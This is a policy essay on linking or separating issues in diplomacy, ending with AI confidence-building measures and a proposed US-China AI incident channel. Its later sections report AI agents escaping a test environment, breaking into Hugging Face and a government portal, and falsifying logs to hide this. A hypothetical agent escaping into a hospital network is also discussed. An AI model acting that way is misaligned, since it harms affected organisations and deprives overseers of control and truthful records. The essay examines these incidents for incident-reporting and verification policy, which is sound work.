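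Each leader wanted the exchange for domestic reasons. Sato had publicly promised to recover Okinawa. Nixon owed political debts to the textile industry in the American South, and feared that Congress would otherwise pass much wider trade restrictions. He said privately that protecting textiles was not worthwhile in itself. The agreement also included a $405 million payment for improvements the American military had made on Okinawa, a sum that both governments could present as compensation.

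Sato insisted that the textile promise stay secret, which probably made it harder to keep. Japanese voters who wanted Okinawa back did not know about the bargain, so they could not press the textile companies to accept it. Sato repeatedly sent word that he meant to honour his promise, but the companies were an important part of his political coalition.

The exchange produced a promise from Sato in 1969, but Japan carried it out only after two years of further threats. The White House reminded Sato that southern senators could block Okinawa's return if he did not keep his word. In September 1971 Nixon told Japan's foreign minister that 15 October was the last date for a friendly settlement, and would not say what would happen after that. Japan signed on that day, and the Senate approved Okinawa's return on 10 November.

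A government can be unwilling to link two issues because doing so would damage a more important negotiation, or unable to because its threat isn't credible. When some of Nixon's advisers suggested threatening to withdraw troops from Taiwan to win textile limits there, he and Kissinger refused because it could disturb the opening to China they were secretly arranging. In a trade dispute with Canada, they had no security threat to make, since the United States could hardly stop defending its neighbour.

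### Russia, the Kyoto Protocol and the WTO

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. It could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had 17 per cent.

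Russia also wanted to join the WTO, and it had to settle terms with the European Union first. In a May 2004 deal, the EU accepted gradual increases in Russia's low domestic gas prices. President Putin said the EU's flexibility had helped, and that Russia would move faster towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. EU officials denied a formal trade-off. Russia completed ratification that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

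This looks like an exchange in which each side gave up something it valued less than what it got. Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level after the collapse of Soviet industry, so its Kyoto target required almost no effort. Russia could also hope to sell spare emission allowances. The EU got Russian ratification, which rescued a treaty that European governments had spent years defending.

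Putin may have planned to ratify the Kyoto Protocol anyway and delayed to get better trade terms. Some of his advisers strongly opposed the treaty, though, so the EU could not be sure. Russia also took a risk by ratifying first, because the EU could support its bid to join the WTO but could not admit it without the agreement of the other members. Russia joined in August 2012, almost eight years after it ratified Kyoto.

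### Which predictions hold up?

The evidence most clearly supports the prediction that governments can reach more agreements by exchanging concessions they value differently. Poast's alliance study, the Berlin agreements and Russia's ratification of Kyoto all support it, although Poast's figures may overstate the effect because of hidden differences between negotiations.

The cases also support Putnam's argument that leaders have to bargain at home as well as abroad. Sato promised textile limits he could not impose, and Nixon promised normal tariffs that Congress then refused to grant. A government considering a linked deal therefore needs to know whether the other leader can deliver the promised benefit.

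There is less evidence that linkage can enforce a deal. The buffer-state results and Romania's retreat in 1983 are consistent with the argument about spare enforcement power in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*. Afghanistan also fits the theory, but as a link with too little enforcement power behind it. None of these cases provides a direct measure of spare enforcement power, so it is easy to conclude after a threat fails that there was too little.

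Threats seem to work best when the target already enjoys a valuable benefit and knows how to keep it. Some recent American trade agreements use such threats for security purposes. *US Poison Pills and the Limits of Dual Engagement* examines clauses in two of these agreements that could penalise Cambodia and Malaysia for making certain deals with American rivals. The clauses' effect probably depends on how much each country relies on exports, what other markets it has, and how it expects the United States to treat it if the agreement ends. A country that expects new American tariffs whatever it does has little reason to comply.

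There is little evidence for or against Morrow's warning that offering to link issues in a crisis can look like weakness. Poast's results suggest that trade offers usually do not spoil alliance talks, but would-be allies have less reason to look for signs of weakness than governments close to war.

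## Is it better to link issues or keep them apart?

Most confidence-building measures (CBMs) protect cooperation on one narrow interest that rivals share, such as avoiding collisions at sea, from their disputes over other issues. This separation is known as compartmentalisation. Issue linkage does the opposite by tying the shared interest to those disputes.

Governments that favour linkage fear that a rival will cooperate only where it suits the rival and press its advantage everywhere else, as Nixon complained of Moscow in 1969. Those that favour compartmentalisation fear that one quarrel will stop all cooperation, including the arrangements they would need if the quarrel became dangerous. Ashford (2021), in *Reality Check #1*, notes that some frameworks for CBMs in Asia require the parties to resolve their disputes first, so she recommends narrow, simple agreements between two countries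 that can go ahead while disputes remain.

### The Helsinki package

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best-known case for linking. The Soviet Union had wanted a European conference since the 1950s, mainly so that every government on the continent would accept the borders left by the Second World War. West European governments wanted Moscow to accept human rights as a principle of relations between states and to make practical promises about contact between people. The Final Act therefore called on governments to help divided families reunite, allow marriages between citizens of different states and improve conditions for foreign journalists.

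Each side limited its concessions. West Germany insisted on a sentence saying that borders could change peacefully and by agreement, which kept German unification possible. The United States still refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Some Soviet leaders worried about the human rights provisions. According to Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that Moscow would remain master in its own house. Both sides could accept the package partly because each expected its own concession to matter little.

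The 1975 Helsinki Final Act covered borders and human rights, but it also included advance notice of military exercises, which neither superpower much wanted. The 35 states took decisions by consensus, so the smaller countries that wanted advance notice had some leverage over governments that cared more about borders or human rights. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in central Europe separately, in Vienna, from 1973 to 1989 and never reached an agreement.

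Linkage later delayed the military measures too. At a follow-up meeting that opened in Madrid in November 1980, the Soviet Union wanted a conference on military security and Western governments wanted more on human rights. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the talks stalled and then broke off for eight months. They ended in September 1983 with another package that combined a mandate for the Stockholm conference on CBMs with expert meetings on human rights and family contacts. The Stockholm conference produced the first inspections that states had no right to refuse, but negotiators had taken almost three years to agree to hold it.

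Historians disagree about what the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act achieved. Dissidents founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to monitor Soviet compliance, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Act in their Charter 77 manifesto in 1977. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the text gave such groups a recognised standard and foreign allies, and so helped undermine communist rule. The historian Sarah Snyder also credits a network of activists and Western officials with keeping human rights on the diplomatic agenda until Gorbachev was ready to respond.

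Sceptics point out that the Soviet authorities jailed most of the Moscow group's members, and that the group disbanded in 1982. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), the historian Stephen Kotkin argued that organised opposition was small almost everywhere in eastern Europe except Poland, and that the communist establishments brought down their own system. The two views are partly compatible, since a standard that had little effect under Brezhnev could have become useful under Gorbachev. But Moscow received political recognition on the day of signing, and the West then had no way to enforce the human rights promises for a decade.

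### Arms control during other conflicts

The United States and the Soviet Union often continued arms talks while they disputed other issues. When the Soviet air force shot down the Korean airliner KAL 007 in September 1983, President Reagan condemned the attack but sent his negotiators back to the missile talks in Geneva. The Soviet delegation walked out that November over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, the subject of the talks.

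Freeman (2025), in *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, treats it as a crucial lesson of the Cold War that the superpowers upheld the bargains they struck. That is too generous, because the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. Still, neither side abandoned the treaty over the violation at the time.

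New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, is a more recent example. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO suspended practical cooperation with Moscow, but the United States and Russia kept inspecting each other's nuclear bases. Both met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline. Each still wanted to know what the other had deployed, and neither thought stopping the inspections would change what happened in Ukraine.

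### The attempt to separate climate from other disputes

President Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, tried to give climate talks with China the same protection. In January 2021 he called climate a "critical standalone issue" and said Washington would never trade its other disputes with Beijing for progress on it (Terra Daily, *US will work with China on climate despite other differences*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected the idea almost at once, saying that cooperation in specific areas was unlike "flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (The China Project, *Beijing rejects idea of climate as 'standalone issue' in U.S.-China relations*, 2021).

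In September 2021, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told U.S. climate envoy John Kerry that an oasis of climate cooperation could not last if deserts surrounded it, according to CNN (2021). The two countries still issued a joint declaration at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow two months later. *U.S.-China Climate Relations Look Up After COP26* (2022), an article in The Wire China, predicted that their intense dialogue would lead to practical cooperation, but China suspended the talks seven months after it was published.

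According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Beijing might resist separation because Chinese officials did not want to give Washington a political win on climate without getting concessions elsewhere. Suppose the climate talks are worth 6 to the United States and 2 to China. If the talks stay separate, China gets 2. If China agrees to them only in exchange for a concession that leaves the United States 4 worse off and China 4 better off, China gets 6 and the United States is still 2 better off than with no talks. By announcing how much it wanted to protect the talks, Washington may also have made them look like a better bargaining chip.

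### When a channel becomes a bargaining chip

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Within days, China, which regards Taiwan as its own territory, announced eight countermeasures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate. Some of the talks resumed sooner than others.

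| Channel | August 2022 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | Leaders agreed to resume them in November 2022; joint statement in November 2023 |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Suspended | Working group met in January 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | Video call in September 2024 |

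The ministry's list doesn't include a hotline, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing suspended one. Even a working hotline is of little use if one side won't answer. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Ashford had already noted China's reluctance to use the defence telephone link. Freeman writes that Xi Jinping treats military contact as dependent on good relations, and that hotlines are often among the first things affected when China objects to American policy on Taiwan.

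Closing a channel when tensions rise makes it least reliable when it is most useful. Suppose two governments close a channel during the ten tensest months out of 100, and 60 per cent of crises begin in those months. The channel is then open 90 per cent of the time, but it is open at the start of only 40 per cent of crises.

China's gains are harder to identify. The suspensions might have discouraged another visit like Pelosi's. Her successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of travelling to Taiwan, but the large military exercises that China held after Pelosi's visit probably influenced that choice more than the suspended talks did. China gained more clearly from suspending cooperation on drugs. When it agreed to resume that cooperation in November 2023, the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute, as Beijing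 had long demanded.

The US and China have held their maritime meetings twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. But China cancelled arms control talks that same year over American weapons sales to Taiwan, as Freeman notes. Better relations in one area therefore did not mean that Beijing had stopped linking issues.

Contacts increased in 2026. A summit in Washington in September produced the agreement to set up an AI incident channel, and China said afterwards that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss the memorandum. UA.News describes this as the first meeting of their crisis-communication working group, but *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*,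 in Global Times, reports that the Chinese defence ministry called it the fourth.

The group first met by video in October 2020. According to a statement published by Defense-Aerospace, the two sides agreed then that it was important to set up ways to communicate quickly in a crisis. Six years later they again agreed that it was important to develop practical ways to communicate, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. Later that November the two navies held their annual safety meeting in Shanghai while Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that the Chinese navy presented the meeting as a way to carry out what the leaders had agreed. Talks that depend on a successful summit may end if a later summit goes badly.

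### The end of New START

New START outlasted the Crimean crisis but not the full-scale war in Ukraine. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while NATO countries openly sought its defeat in Ukraine.

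Putin's link was less arbitrary than China's link between Taiwan and climate. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian strategic bomber base two months before the suspension, and he accused the West of helping with such attacks. If he believed that, he would have seen American inspectors at such bases as a military danger. But he could also use the suspension to pressure Washington over Ukraine, and the two motives are hard to separate.

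Russia promised to respect the limits on warheads and to keep sending warnings of missile launches. It had stopped the parts of the treaty that gave Americans access and information, and kept those it could carry out by itself. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered to discuss nuclear arms control separately from other disputes. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the offer in January 2024, saying Moscow could not separate arms control from American support for Ukraine.

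New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and not because Russia had suspended it. Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump never accepted and wanted China in any new treaty. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. Washington had in effect added China to the bargain without adding anything China wanted.

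On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) also reports. The war in Ukraine was continuing, so it did not prevent all contact, but arms control did not follow. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) quotes the Kremlin complaining in late September that negotiations should already have begun.

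Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### When joint agreements work better than separate ones

Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, ask when states prefer to manage two issues under one set of rules and institutions. They argue that negative spillovers, where cooperation on one issue gets in the way of cooperation on the other, encourage states to combine the issues, but that positive spillovers, where cooperation on one helps with the other, do not.

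Suppose country A cares about issue 1 and country B about issue 2. An agreement on issue 1 would benefit A by 6 but harm B by 4 on issue 2. If they negotiated both issues together, they might find a version that would benefit A by 5 and harm B by only 1, which would raise the total gain from 2 to 4. If the original agreement instead helped B by 2, B would benefit without taking part. Combining the issues would then add little, and would let B hold up the agreement to demand more.

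The Montreal Protocol shows that solving one environmental problem can worsen or ease another. Under the treaty, manufacturers replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016, governments agreed under the same treaty to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well. The original chemicals also trapped heat, so phasing them out had slowed global warming without any joint agreement on climate.

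Johnson and Urpelainen's theory may also help explain why Washington and Beijing disagree about military channels. In Washington's view, avoiding a collision makes everything else easier, and this positive spillover is a reason to keep the channel separate. Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast, and safety rules make those patrols less risky. Chinese officials have reportedly compared such rules to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. On that view the spillover is negative, and China has a reason to discuss safety and the patrols together. The theory is about lasting institutions, though, which are much more complex than a telephone line.

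### Link what is exchanged, shield what is needed in a crisis

A government might conclude from these cases that it should link the things it wants to exchange and shield the things it would need in a crisis. Helsinki supports linking, because neither borders nor human rights would have produced an agreement alone. Climate talks are arguably suited to linking too, since neither Washington nor Beijing needed them to prevent a war. Kerry ruled out the trades that might have made the talks more valuable to Beijing, and nobody knows whether China would have accepted such a trade on terms acceptable to Washington.

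The US-Soviet naval agreement is evidence for keeping issues apart. Its 1980 review meeting went ahead despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, giving the Americans a chance to complain about dangerous behaviour at sea. When China cancelled its maritime meetings with the United States in 2022, the two militaries lost a regular place to raise such complaints for 20 months.

A crisis channel can still begin as part of a package. The Helsinki rules on giving notice of military manoeuvres began that way, and governments did not have to withdraw them whenever they quarrelled over human rights. The danger comes from enforcement linkage, which would make a breach on another issue, real or wrongly suspected, a reason to close the channel.

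The rule is hard to follow because one government cannot protect a channel alone. The channels that last tend to be routine, technical and useful to both sides, such as the Russian launch warnings. Suspending them would send a weak political message and expose the government that did it to the same risk of an accident as the other side. Governments are more tempted to cancel high-level talks because everyone notices the cancellation. A government that wants a channel to survive might therefore assign it to working officers, use it often and avoid presenting each meeting as a diplomatic achievement.

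Inspections fall partly under both halves of the rule, because governments exchange access to each other's bases as part of a bargain, but what inspectors learn can also prevent panic later. Russia's decision in 2023 suggests that inspections are especially hard to keep separate from other disputes during a war, when the host may think that the visitors are helping its enemy. Governments can more easily maintain limits that each side can monitor by satellite and warnings that each can send from its own territory.

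## Can confidence-building measures work between states on AI?

The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 is a narrow, technical arrangement of a kind that has sometimes survived bad relations between rivals. It could help the two governments deal with an accident before either mistakes it for an attack. Neither government will learn from it what the other intends to do with advanced AI, and officials can use it only if the private companies that build the systems tell them about accidents.

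### What researchers have proposed

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The participants came from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe the six kinds of CBM they chose.

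| Measure | What it would do | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Let a government ask whether a person or an AI system caused an incident | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Warn others about accidents, near misses and unexpected behaviour | Nobody has agreed on what counts as an incident |
| System cards | Describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders may be unable to check them |
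| Content provenance and watermarks | Help people tell real footage from AI-generated material | An adversary may remove or forge the marks |
| Joint red-teaming and exercises | Let experts attack a model together to find its weaknesses, or let officials rehearse a crisis | An attacker could use the weaknesses they find |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Let different countries run the same safety tests | The results may reveal what a model can do |

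Some of these measures deal with false information and others with uncertainty about a rival's systems. In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. A reliable way to trace footage to its source would help people reject such a video quickly. System cards are meant to make AI models easier to understand, but Shoker and colleagues accept that a rival may exaggerate or understate what its models can do. They therefore recommend combining the cards with joint red-teaming.

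The American defence scholars Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Paul Scharre had already proposed measures for armed forces in several works published in 2020 and 2021. These included military talks about AI, common testing standards, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, areas where such vehicles would not operate, and human control over nuclear launches. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for ships and aircraft. If an uncrewed boat cuts across a warship's path, the crew cannot tell whether a person ordered the manoeuvre. With agreed rules, both navies would know what to expect and have a way to complain.

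For a 2024 study, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked government delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score ten suggested measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. The study, Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, has the same title as the workshop's.

| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Expected impact |
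|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the highest-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates were most willing to accept a step each government can take alone, and they expected the most from principles that would commit governments to something. The differences are small, and the scores are only the opinions of delegates at one workshop. A national strategy would be a weak signal of good intent, since a government with hostile plans could publish one just as easily. Military talks did well on both scores, perhaps because they deal with serious dangers without requiring a promise.

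### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their governments held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Six months later the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks then lapsed. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first on AI under Trump. That September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents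 that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that he did not explain how the system would work.

Both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that month, but their statements differ in several ways:

- **The name.** The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
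- **The date.** The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026".
- **The aim.** The White House described an exchange of views on risks and benefits. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

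Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like it too. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless if both governments mean the same technology, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. An official who took the word literally might decide that a fairly simple program breaking into a hospital's computers was not an "SI incident".

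The disagreement about aims is likely to matter more. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to the US government broadcaster VOA. An incident channel does not require the two governments to settle this disagreement, which is one reason it was easier to agree on than common rules.

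Neither government explained in September how the channel would operate. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit closed, says the summit had produced no formal AI agreement.

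Bessent said a little more on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. His wording suggests the channel was still not ready more than six weeks after the summit.

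Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The VOA and Reuters reports on the outcome do not mention a list of triggers, named contacts or a separate session of the AI dialogue. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Human control of military decisions

After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him saying first that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles might violate the first version but not the second. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement,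 so there is no text to show which version Trump and Xi agreed to.

It is also unclear what a human would have to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may have no time to question it, even though he or she takes part in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

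The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower, and both governments put it in writing. But neither promise is easy to check, because a rival cannot see how an officer reached a decision. Both promises may still be useful inside each military if officers can cite them against a plan to automate too much.

A promise to keep humans in charge also does not protect against false information, since a person can order an attack because of a mistaken report. The article in War on the Rocks (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American military operations against Iran.

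### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a Shanghai hospital, and the hospital's records system fails. Nobody in the American government ordered this or knows about it.

Similar incidents have already happened. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's article on the proposed channel.

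The hospital would probably notice the intrusion before the company. Its staff might see strange logins from rented servers in a third country but could not easily tell whether an escaped agent, a criminal gang or an intelligence service was behind them. The company would have the best evidence but might not realise the agent had escaped. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI found only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

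Each government then needs to hear about the incident from its own side. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give a hospital at most four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. The American company may have much longer, because California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so a company might not have to report an intrusion that hurt nobody. Beijing could therefore know about the intrusion days before anyone in Washington did.

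Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A Chinese AI agent entering an American hospital would pose a similar problem. Shoker and colleagues cite a researcher who thinks Chinese officials are anxious to avoid blame for mistakes, which could discourage them from reporting bad news to their superiors.

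Washington and Beijing would also need to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning triggered by unauthorised access could arrive while the hospital still had time to protect itself, whereas one triggered by serious harm might arrive after its systems had failed.

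The earlier trigger could produce too many warnings. If agents made 500 unauthorised entries a year and five caused serious harm, officials would receive about ten notices a week, 99 per cent of which would concern minor events. To avoid this, technical staff could exchange notices whenever an agent entered the network of a hospital, power grid or similar facility, and alert senior officials only if there was a risk of serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both countries' leaders should quickly hear about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

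Finally, Beijing has to decide whether the intrusion was an accident. Suppose it initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the American government ordered an attack. Washington can send a notice with technical details that help the hospital remove the agent, say only that it was an accident, or say nothing.

| What Washington does | How often it would do so after an accident | How often it would do so after ordering an attack | Beijing's new estimate that it was an attack |
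|---|---|---|---|
| Sends technical details | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| Sends a bare assurance | 30% | 35% | 33% |
| Says nothing | 20% | 60% | 56% |

With these illustrative numbers, the assurance alone achieves nothing, because an attacker would give one about as often as an innocent government would. The technical details might include the addresses of the servers the agent was using, the passwords it had stolen and the weakness that let it in. They are convincing because sharing them would ruin a real attack, but less so once the damage is complete, because an attacker then loses little by sharing them.

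Washington's silence makes Beijing more suspicious, although Washington might be silent only because the company has not told it anything. A communication channel can therefore increase the danger if both sides expect prompt warnings but companies are slow to report to their own governments.

Earlier accidents show how hard it can be to persuade the victim that the harm was unintended. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. The United States later blamed outdated maps and paid compensation, but China did not accept the explanation. Some Pakistani leaders still doubt that India's stray missile of 2022 was an accident. A government could also attack deliberately and blame an escaped AI agent, and that excuse will become more believable as real escapes become more common.

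### How well does the Cold War comparison hold?

AI models are harder to monitor than tanks, which inspectors could count at Cold War exercises. A model is a file that its owner can copy and move, and the file's size does not reveal what the model can do. Shoker and colleagues note that efforts to detect misuse have therefore focused on hardware, but they doubt that controlling hardware will be enough, because people can adapt models that are already available.

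This is a serious obstacle to verifying limits on AI, but a smaller one for an incident channel. Neither the 1963 hotline nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement required anyone to count weapons. The naval agreement is probably the better model, but AI incidents may be harder to attribute. A captain could see which ship had come too close, while a hospital may not know whose AI agent has entered its network, or whether it was an AI agent at all.

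Cyber incidents are a closer precedent. In 2013 the United States and Russia began using their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to communicate about them, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, as War on the Rocks notes. The warning arrived, but Russia has always denied responsibility, and a communication line cannot make a government admit what it did.

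Private companies hold most of the facts about AI incidents, whereas Cold War measures covered ships and tanks that belonged to governments. The Straits Times describes private-sector involvement as missing from the American proposal. A legal duty to report would help if it covered near misses and set short deadlines, but the reports might still be unreliable. Puscas notes that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit forms about their research, but many do not do so regularly, and some make innocent mistakes because they are short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate. A rival could easily take such errors for concealment.

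Governments and companies also have good reasons to keep incidents secret. A notice that explains how an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems may reveal a security flaw that others can exploit, and rivals learn from it what an unreleased model can do. Trump said after the September summit that a country in the lead should not "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

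Shoker and colleagues reply that safety research and performance research are separate, so rivals can share one without the other. That is true of some research, such as a better way to label AI-generated video, which does not make anyone's model more capable. But a report that an agent escaped from a sealed test reveals both a safety failure and a hacking ability. Other industries reduce this problem by removing names from reports or sending the reports to a trusted third party. Triolo thinks the US-China channel could stay useful during tension, but its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

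Technical verification could let a company show that its records of an incident are unaltered while disclosing very little. Every hour, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of that hour's activity logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and deposit it with a neutral body. After an incident, it would hand over only the logs from the relevant hour. The other government could recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one on deposit. A match would show that nobody had changed the logs since the deposit, but not that they were accurate or complete to begin with. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so a fingerprint might match a false record. To prevent this, the company would have to keep its logs somewhere the agent could not reach.

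Rules on AI may also become outdated before governments agree on them. The 2023 workshop left out cyber risks, partly because other bodies were already working on them. Three years later, AI agents breaking into computer networks were the most obvious reason for an incident channel. Similarly, Puscas writes that advances in science may make the forms for biological research outdated.

Shoker and colleagues argue that CBMs suit a fast-moving technology because governments can revise them more easily than treaties. But governments still have to agree to the revisions, and Russia blocked updates to the Vienna Document for years. A rule may last longer if it describes what happened, such as unauthorised entry into a hospital, rather than the size or design of the model responsible, because it would apply equally well to agents that nobody has built yet.

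### Is the dialogue symbolic, or a way to gain time?

Some critics worry that talks will help a rival catch up, for example by giving it a reason to ask the leading state to slow down or relax its trade controls. Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious, saying Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026).

The incident channel gives them little reason for this fear. As War on the Rocks points out, it does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them. The dialogue also had not softened American trade policy by November. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Wider talks could help a rival more, especially if officials delayed other measures to protect the talks or exchanged detailed information about advanced models.

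The criticism that the dialogue is symbolic is harder to answer. The 2024 talks in Geneva did not lead to regular meetings. The new dialogue appears in China's list of summit results alongside tariff cuts and the loan of two giant pandas. Beijing has also suspended other channels when relations worsened. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating CBMs can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He thinks China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

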